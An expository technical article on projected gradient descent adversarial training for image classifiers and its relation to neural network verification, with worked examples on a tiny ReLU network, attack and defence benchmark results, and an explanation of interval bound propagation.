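# Projected gradient descent adversarial training and the regularisers later borrowed from neural network verification

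## Resisting attacks and proving robustness

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change the prediction. At each training step, an attack alters the example to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out the method in June 2017 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

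PGD-trained networks resist known attacks well, but proving that no attack could succeed is a separate task. Neural network verification addresses it by deriving mathematical guarantees about a network's possible outputs. Verifiers mostly fail on PGD-trained networks. De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that, despite sustained progress, they still cannot certify such networks in reasonable time. Researchers have responded by keeping the attack in training and adding regularisers borrowed from verification.

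### Scores, margins and small changes

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For robustness, the gaps between scores matter more than the scores themselves, so it is easier to work with the margin z, which is the score for the correct class minus the score for a rival class. Each rival has its own margin, and the prediction is correct when all the margins are positive.

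Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins:

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−z_k)), summing over the rival classes k.

Large positive margins bring the loss close to zero. With only one other class, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, so a margin of zero gives ln 2, about 0.693. For any number of classes, a loss below ln 2 implies that every margin is positive.

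In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip a network's prediction. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while far smaller adversarial changes caused the network to misclassify every image.

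A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed much of this to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the score by εmn. Each input changes by only ε, but the shift grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of them.

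The standard limit on the attacker is therefore a perturbation ball around an input x, which contains all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε. This is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and its shape is a box. It is convenient but leaves out many real attacks. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, give the examples of specially made glasses that fooled face recognition and plain rotations.

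### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(h) = max(0, h). Here is a classifier with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, which the later sections reuse:

h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, z = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2) − 0.2.

The input is (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.2. On the unaltered input, h1 is 1.0 and h2 is 0.2, so the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The prediction is correct because the margin is positive, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 0.437.

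Is it correct everywhere in the perturbation ball? There x1 runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.6. That keeps h1 between 0.6 and 1.4, always positive, so the first ReLU changes nothing. But h2 runs from −0.2 to 0.6. The second ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign within the ball, and the proof has to take the two cases in turn:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the margin simplifies to 2·x2 − 0.2. Since x2 is at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.2.
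- If x1 < x2, the second ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.2. Both inputs now exceed or equal 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.6.

The smallest margin in the ball is therefore 0.2, for example at (0.6, 0.2). It is positive, so no permitted change can flip the prediction.

One unstable ReLU gives two cases, and n of them can give as many as 2^n. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, February 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. Its test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, so the number of cases could reach 2^300, or about 10^90. The Reluplex verifier still proved several properties of these networks, because in practice it could ignore many of the ReLUs and split into cases only when it had to.

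### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD against a small network on an image of an "eight", with ε = 0.1, taking 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network correctly classified the worst image that PGD found, but an exhaustive search of the same ε-ball found an image that the network classified as a "two".

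Verifiers address the same question by instead computing limits that the margins cannot cross. A useful verifier must be sound, meaning that the property holds whenever it reports a proof. An incomplete verifier is fast and sound, but its limits may be loose, so it can fail to prove something true. A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, as the two-case argument above did. In practice, complete verifiers time out on some images, and those images may still be safe.

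Three versions of the loss express the difference. The worst-case loss, L*, is the largest loss that any input in the perturbation ball produces. Ideally one would train on it, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. The adversarial loss, L_adv, is the loss at whichever input an attack found. That input lies in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. The verified loss, L_ver, is the loss computed from a verifier's guaranteed lower limits on the margins. Cross-entropy rises when any margin falls, so putting in margins that are too pessimistic can only overstate the loss. As De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, lay out, this gives for every input

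L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_ver.

On the tiny network, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.598. An attack that stopped halfway, at (0.6, 0.3), would find a margin of 0.4 and an adversarial loss of 0.513. The verifier that needs the least computation guarantees only a margin of at least −0.2 here, which gives a verified loss of 0.798. This is above the threshold of 0.693, so the verifier fails to prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

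L_ver is an upper bound on L*, so reducing it to a small value guarantees that L* is small too. A small L_adv gives no such guarantee, because another point in the ball may have a higher loss than the one the attack found. Mądry and colleagues argue that a small value of their training objective guarantees that no permitted attack will work. This is true of L*, the quantity in their formula, but their algorithm lowers L_adv, and they say that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

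### Three accuracies

Published results count test images instead of averaging losses, and three counts recur:

- Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct everywhere in the perturbation ball.

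The true robust accuracy lies between the empirical and certified accuracies, and the gap between them depends on the network. Wong and Kolter, whose method trains on guaranteed bounds, measured both on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1. Their network had an empirical robust accuracy of 95.89% under PGD and a certified accuracy of 94.18%, a gap of less than two percentage points. The figures for an ordinarily trained network were 18.32% and zero.

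Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a looser method if that failed, and counted any image still unresolved as vulnerable. A better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of the same network.

Most papers use the same few datasets and radii, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. They use ε = 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They use 1/255 for both TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ImageNet64, a version of the 1,000-class ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The fractions are multiples of 1/255 because image files usually store each value in 8 bits, which makes 1/255 the smallest change a file can record. MNIST allows much larger radii because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper; Goodfellow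 and colleagues note that people read the digits without difficulty at ε = 0.25.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained networks with PGD in five of these settings and tested them with AutoAttack, a strong standard suite of attacks:

| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% |
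| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% |

They put the certified accuracy at roughly zero in every row, but the evidence for that figure is limited. They ran a complete verifier on the first ten test images, allowed 1,000 seconds for each, and obtained no proofs. If a quarter of all images were provable within the limit, a sample of ten would still yield no proofs about one time in eighteen. Getting no proofs in all five settings makes a share that high unlikely, but the verifier timed out on these images, which does not show that they are vulnerable.

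Certified accuracy on ImageNet64 is low even for networks trained to be verifiable. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.13% of images, against 0.1% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues reported that the best certified result before their own improvements was 9.54%. They compared it with an empirical robust accuracy of 57.70% on full-size ImageNet at 4/255, a radius four times as large.

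### Which came first

Verification is older than PGD training. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the field to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. According to a blog post on that paper, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), their main test case was a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. They proved that its output stayed within a safe range. They also added the verifier's false alarms to the training data, which produced a network whose outputs kept closer to that range. So verification was already being used in training in 2010, though only to supply extra examples. The tools grew slowly, and Katz and colleagues later described earlier ones as limited to 10 or 20 hidden neurons.

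Adversarial training predates PGD. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the output of a one-step attack, which cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

PGD training predates most of the work that puts guaranteed bounds into the training loss. One possible exception is Hein and Andriushchenko's *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, which appeared in May 2017, a month before the paper by Mądry and colleagues. Its guarantee divides the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can change near the input. No perturbation smaller than the result can reduce the margin to zero. On the tiny network that rate is 2 per unit of ε, so the same reasoning proves robustness up to 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, which happens to be exact. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out their own bounds for Euclidean distance and for networks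 with one hidden layer. They also derived a training penalty from the guarantee, which penalises differences between the gradients of the class scores, and tried it with and without adversarial training.

That makes them the first researchers discussed here to combine adversarial training with a penalty derived from a formal guarantee. But the penalty measures steepness only at the training points, while the guarantee depends on the maximum steepness over a whole neighbourhood. The quantity they minimised was therefore not a bound, and Wong and Kolter made the same distinction in calling it a surrogate.

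Wong and Kolter's method, from November 2017, trained on a guaranteed bound and worked for networks with several layers. In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, and Gowal and colleagues followed with bounds that needed less computation and scaled to larger networks. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which needs the least computation of these, passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. Its bounds are loose, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best current methods of training for provable robustness still rely on it.

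## How PGD adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with its worst-case loss over the perturbation ball, which gives the objective

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct class, x + δ ranges over the perturbation ball, and E is the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is L*. An attack on the network tries to find L*, and robust training looks for weights that make it small. Min-max objectives like this are older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald, starting with a 1939 paper.

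Neither half of the min-max problem can be solved exactly in practice, so PGD adversarial training approximates both with gradients. Training updates the weights using backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how the loss changes with each weight. The attack uses the same procedure to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel.

### One step or several

Close to an input, the loss is roughly linear: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the slope in coordinate i. If this were exact, the worst perturbation would be easy to find. It would move every coordinate by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative, and raise the loss by ε Σ |g_i|. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on in 2014:

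x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)).

FGSM needs only one gradient, but the slopes at the starting point can be misleading further away. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇x L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

The step size is η. The projection Π moves any point outside the perturbation ball to the nearest point inside it. Because the ball is a box, Π clips each coordinate to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, and for images also to the range of valid pixel values. The attack usually begins at a random point in the ball. Taking the sign of the gradient makes η easier to choose, because each step moves a pixel by η however steep the loss is.

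The tiny network from the previous section illustrates both attacks. Its original input is (0.6, 0.4), ε is 0.2, and the smallest margin in the ball is 0.2. Suppose the random start is the corner (0.4, 0.6). At that point x1 < x2, so the second ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.2. Lowering either coordinate raises the loss, so both attacks try to lower x1 and x2.

| | Position after projection | Margin | Loss |
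|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| One FGSM step of 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| PGD, first step of 0.1 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| PGD, second step | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| PGD, third step | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| PGD, fourth step | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.598 |

The FGSM step lands at (0.2, 0.4), outside the ball, and the projection moves it to (0.4, 0.4). The margin there is 0.6, no lower than at the original input. PGD passes through the same point and continues. Once x2 is below x1, the second ReLU is active and only x2 affects the margin, so the fourth step changes only x2. PGD ends at the true minimum of the margin, and the adversarial loss equals L*.

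This comparison somewhat overstates PGD's advantage. Its four steps cover twice the distance, and a single step of 0.4 from the same corner would have reached the same point. FGSM normally starts from the original input instead, and one step of 0.2 from there reaches (0.6, 0.2), where the margin is also 0.2. Recalculating the slopes matters more in large networks, where they can change sign many times within the ball.

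### The training loop

PGD adversarial training runs this attack on every batch before it updates the weights:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of images x with labels y
    x' = x + uniform random noise between -ε and ε in each pixel
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + η · sign(g)
        x' = clip x' to [x - ε, x + ε] and to [0, 1]
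    G = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ
    θ = θ - learning rate · G
```

Mądry and colleagues used K = 40 steps of size η = 0.01 on MNIST, and K = 7 steps of size η = 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They ran the attack once per image in each pass through the data, because the image would get a new random start in the next pass. The inner loop accounts for most of the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

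The second-to-last line of the loop treats the attacked image x' as fixed, which is a shortcut because the attack would produce a different image if the weights were different.

### Danskin's theorem and its missing assumptions

The usual justification for the shortcut is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a compact set of δ, which a perturbation ball is. Suppose that g is differentiable in θ and that its gradient is continuous in θ and δ together. If exactly one δ* attains the maximum, then

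∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*).

To compute how the worst-case loss changes with the weights, one can find the worst input, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss at that input with respect to the weights. The worst input shifts as the weights change, but for a very small change in the weights, this shift has a negligible effect on the maximum loss.

We can see this on the tiny network by putting a weight w in front of the second ReLU, so that z = ReLU(h1) − w · ReLU(h2) − 0.2, with w = 1 at the start. At the point that PGD found, (0.4, 0.2), h2 is 0.2, so lowering w by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.02. The smallest margin in the ball also rises, from 0.2 to 0.22. At the point that FGSM found, (0.4, 0.4), h2 is zero and the margin does not depend on w, so training on that point would leave w unchanged, even though lowering it would raise the smallest margin.

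Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that training real networks violates the theorem's assumptions in two ways. First, ReLUs and max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest of several values) put kinks in the loss, so its gradient is not continuous. They argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. The second violation is more serious, because the theorem needs the global maximum and PGD finds local ones. They respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the point PGD found is the maximum. The weight update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but the theorem no longer covers the rest of the ball, so the gap between L_adv and L* remains.

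A further problem arises when several inputs tie for the maximum. The theorem then gives only directional derivatives, and the rate of change in a direction h is the largest value of h · ∇θ g among the tied inputs. Stepping against the gradient at one tied input may therefore not lower φ, although Mądry and colleagues conclude that it does. For example, if g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, then φ(θ) = |θ|, and every δ ties at θ = 0. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, and stepping against it makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. The tiny network also has ties, along the edge x2 = 0.2, but reducing w lowers the loss at every tied point, so the update works.

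Danskin's theorem therefore motivates the method but does not prove that it works. Better evidence comes from the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on adversarial training examples fell fairly steadily on both datasets.

### What 100,000 restarts found

Adversarial training depends on how close PGD gets to the maximum loss, so Mądry and colleagues examined the loss surface. They started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball around each of a handful of test images and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

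The final losses for each image were tightly grouped, with no extreme outliers, but the runs ended in different places. The distances between the end points were about the same as between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points. So the surface has many separate peaks of similar height. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern as ordinary ones, at much lower losses.

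*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* conjectures from its experiments that PGD is in effect a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. The paper compares defending against only these attacks to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power instead of every conceivable attacker.

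The evidence for the conjecture is good but limited. All 100,000 runs used PGD, so a peak that PGD rarely reaches would not show up, as the authors concede. Their MNIST results also suggest that the grouping is not perfectly tight. A 100-step attack with one random start left 91.8% of test images correctly classified, while using the best of 20 starts left 89.3%, so the starting point mattered for about one image in forty.

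### Larger networks and the first results

Separating whole boxes around the data points takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the points themselves. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust training to need larger networks. They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network whose convolutional layers began with 2 and 4 filters. The smallest versions learned to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the final adversarial loss fell.

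"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. With PGD training, the extra capacity mostly helped recover standard accuracy, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Ordinary training gave the wide network 95.2% standard accuracy and 3.5% accuracy under PGD. FGSM training gave it 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD, a collapse that later work on one-step training tries to prevent.

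These are the main results for the final networks:

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack was 100-step PGD with 20 restarts on MNIST and 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave a large improvement, since the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

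Thresholding partly explains the MNIST result. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the robust network's first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter acts as a brightness threshold, so small changes to pixels well below the threshold have no effect. But when the researchers built similar features into networks by hand and trained them without attacks, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The MNIST network's robustness dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

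### Testing the universality claim

In 2018, researchers reported good accuracy under PGD for many proposed defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR that year, all without formal guarantees and all designed to resist attackers who know the network. Seven of them did well because gradient-based attacks could not use their gradients, even though adversarial examples were plentiful. Some included a step with no derivative, some randomised the input, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

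To attack defences that preprocessed the image with a step that has no derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran that step normally in the forward direction and replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These and related attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. They did not break the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept an accuracy of 47% at ε = 0.031, just below 8/255.

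Another way to check for misleading gradients is to attack without them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs at random pairs of nearby points. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, from 75% to below 10%. On a PGD-trained network, SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD: accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA fooled the network on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues considered this supportive, though "far from conclusive".

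Their caution was justified, because two attacks can miss the same examples. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on a network trained with extra unlabelled images, whose accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. A stronger set of attacks later reduced accuracy to 56.03% on the network that the paper's authors supplied for testing, though this may not have been exactly the same one.

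AutoAttack is a stronger set of attacks than ordinary PGD. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss as its two main weaknesses.

Multiplying the tiny network's margin by 1,000 changes neither its predictions nor its robustness, but it makes the loss too flat for PGD to use. The smallest margin in the ball is now 200, and the slopes of the loss are everywhere below 10^−80, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The same scaling would make a vulnerable network look robust. Croce and Hein found something close to this in a published CIFAR-10 network. Even their improved PGD left it with an accuracy of 79.67% when maximising cross-entropy, while the full AutoAttack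 reduced it to 40.22%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss uses the negative of the smallest margin, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The version in AutoAttack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
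- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack uses random search and no gradients.

The new loss strengthened the attack more than the adaptive step did. With cross-entropy loss, the best variant of ordinary PGD reduced average robust accuracy across 43 networks to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted form of the new loss reduced it to 48.53%.

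Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 89.62% to 88.50% for their MNIST network. The MNIST drop was mostly due to Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 88.56% on its own, while either version of Auto-PGD alone left it at 90.57%.

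The universality claim was thus too strong. On CIFAR-10, a better first-order attack beat PGD by almost three points. On MNIST, the best attack used no gradients, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of misleading gradients. Still, PGD overestimated the robustness of PGD-trained networks by only a few points, while many other defences collapsed.

### TRADES and gentler attacks

Researchers have since changed the training loss as well. The best-known variant is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It applies the ordinary loss to the unaltered image and adds a penalty for changing the output under attack:

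L_TRADES = L(x, y) + β · max over x' of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and x' ranges over the perturbation ball. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The coefficient β sets the balance between standard accuracy and robustness. On the tiny network, the divergence reaches its maximum of about 0.019 where the margin is 0.2. With β = 5, the loss is 0.437 + 5 × 0.019 = 0.532.

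Because the penalty does not use the label, it can penalise the network for becoming more confident in the correct answer. This happens if the attack raises the margin instead of lowering it. In the tiny network, raising the margin from 0.6 to 1.0, the highest value in the ball, gives a divergence of 0.0175, almost as much as lowering it to 0.2.

TRADES is a regulariser that does not come from verification. It uses an attack to find x', so the computed penalty can be smaller than the true maximum, just as L_adv can be smaller than L*.

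*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) deliberately weakens the attack by stopping PGD at the first misclassification or a few steps later. Standard PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified the image, which can push examples of one class far into the region of another, where the network cannot easily fit both. The paper reports better standard accuracy, competitive robustness and faster training. This qualifies the advice of Mądry and colleagues to train against the strongest attack available, because a tighter estimate of L* does not always produce a better network.

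### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

PGD training also overfits in a way that ordinary training mostly does not. After a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Leslie Rice and colleagues documented this robust overfitting in 2020. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robust accuracy of a network trained with 10-step PGD fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at its last, while its standard accuracy fell only from 83.71% to 83.21%.

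The simplest remedy is to hold back some training images, attack them after every pass through the rest, and keep the version of the network that classifies them most accurately. This choice of when to stop affects comparisons between methods. RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists the PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues at 53.42% and the original TRADES network at 53.08%. The first network is larger, so the scores don't compare the training methods alone, but much of the early gain over Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% may have come from stopping at the right time.

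More data helps further. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers first added unlabelled photographs and later trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and used their output. The table follows some of the leading results at 8/255, the first six of them from RobustBench. (The TRADES network used the marginally smaller 0.031.)

| Year | Main change | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
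|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer with long training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

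The last row is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues, who replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, an architecture built on attention between image patches. They also measured how much the synthetic images contributed. A smaller transformer reached 56.85% under 40-step PGD when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic. They did not use early stopping and tested the last checkpoint.

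For this architecture, raising β in TRADES from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy by 2.1 points but had little effect on robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

Their 74.97% appears to be the highest AutoAttack result for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 as of late 2026, although RobustBench does not list it. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network as first on the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages. Applied to the 73.71% network, it raises the AutoAttack figure to 75.28%, higher than either result. But it also flattens the gradients, and an attack that works around this with the smooth-replacement technique of Athalye and colleagues lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks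 this entry second.

AutoAttack remains the standard test, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but it is a fixed set of attacks, and a defence can happen to defeat all of them. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular networks.

The top scores also depend on very large training runs. For the much smaller ResNet-18, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a score of 50.45% for the best one-step method. The only method in its comparison that scored higher was a multi-step one that needed several times as much computation. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust networks still have substantially lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

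### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where this progress leads. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the images are. According to the fit, N and D should grow at about the same rate when the images are realistic. The previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%, was therefore too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%.

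The same formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their record network took somewhat more than 10^21, so the forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. They also fitted the formula to only one family of convolutional networks. The transformer of Wu and colleagues later did better with fewer and less realistic images, but with very long training, so the projected amount of computation at least depends on the architecture.

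To find out why accuracy was predicted to stop at 90%, the team examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify them. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, the team put average human accuracy on the full attacked test set at 90.46%, very close to the prediction. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. Excluding these images raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

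Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the close match with the forecast may be partly luck. The figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network and not the people. But the invalid images suggest that 8/255 is too large a radius for some CIFAR-10 pictures. For those pictures, a network that kept its original prediction everywhere in the ball would sometimes be wrong by human standards, so even a perfect classifier should score below 100% on this test, whether the score comes from attacks or proofs.

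## How verifiers bound a network, and why PGD-trained networks are hard to verify

Verifiers differ in how they compute guaranteed lower bounds on the margins. Interval bound propagation and linear relaxations are fast but inexact, and complete methods mostly run one of them many times on smaller parts of the problem.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP works through the network one layer at a time, starting from the input limits x_i − ε and x_i + ε. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds biases b, Gowal and colleagues work with the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each interval:

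μ_new = W μ + b and r_new = |W| r.

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, because in the worst case the changes to the inputs all push the output the same way, whatever the signs of their weights. The new limits are μ_new − r_new and μ_new + r_new. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both limits gives the limits of its output. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

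On the tiny network, the input midpoints are 0.6 and 0.4, and both half-widths are 0.2. The first layer gives h1 a midpoint of 1.0 and h2 a midpoint of 0.2, each with a half-width of 0.4. So h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and h2 between −0.2 and 0.6. After the ReLUs, the intervals are 0.6 to 1.4 and 0 to 0.6. The margin is the first output minus the second, minus 0.2, so its lower limit is

0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2.

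The true minimum is 0.2, but IBP cannot prove that the margin is positive. h1 equals 0.6 only when x1 is 0.4, while h2 equals 0.6 only when x1 is 0.8. IBP does not track how neurons depend on the same inputs, so it combines values that no single input can produce together.

IBP bounds can be loose even when every ReLU is stable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two neurons that compute 2 + x and 2 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Both are always positive and their sum is always 4, but IBP bounds the sum between 3 and 5.

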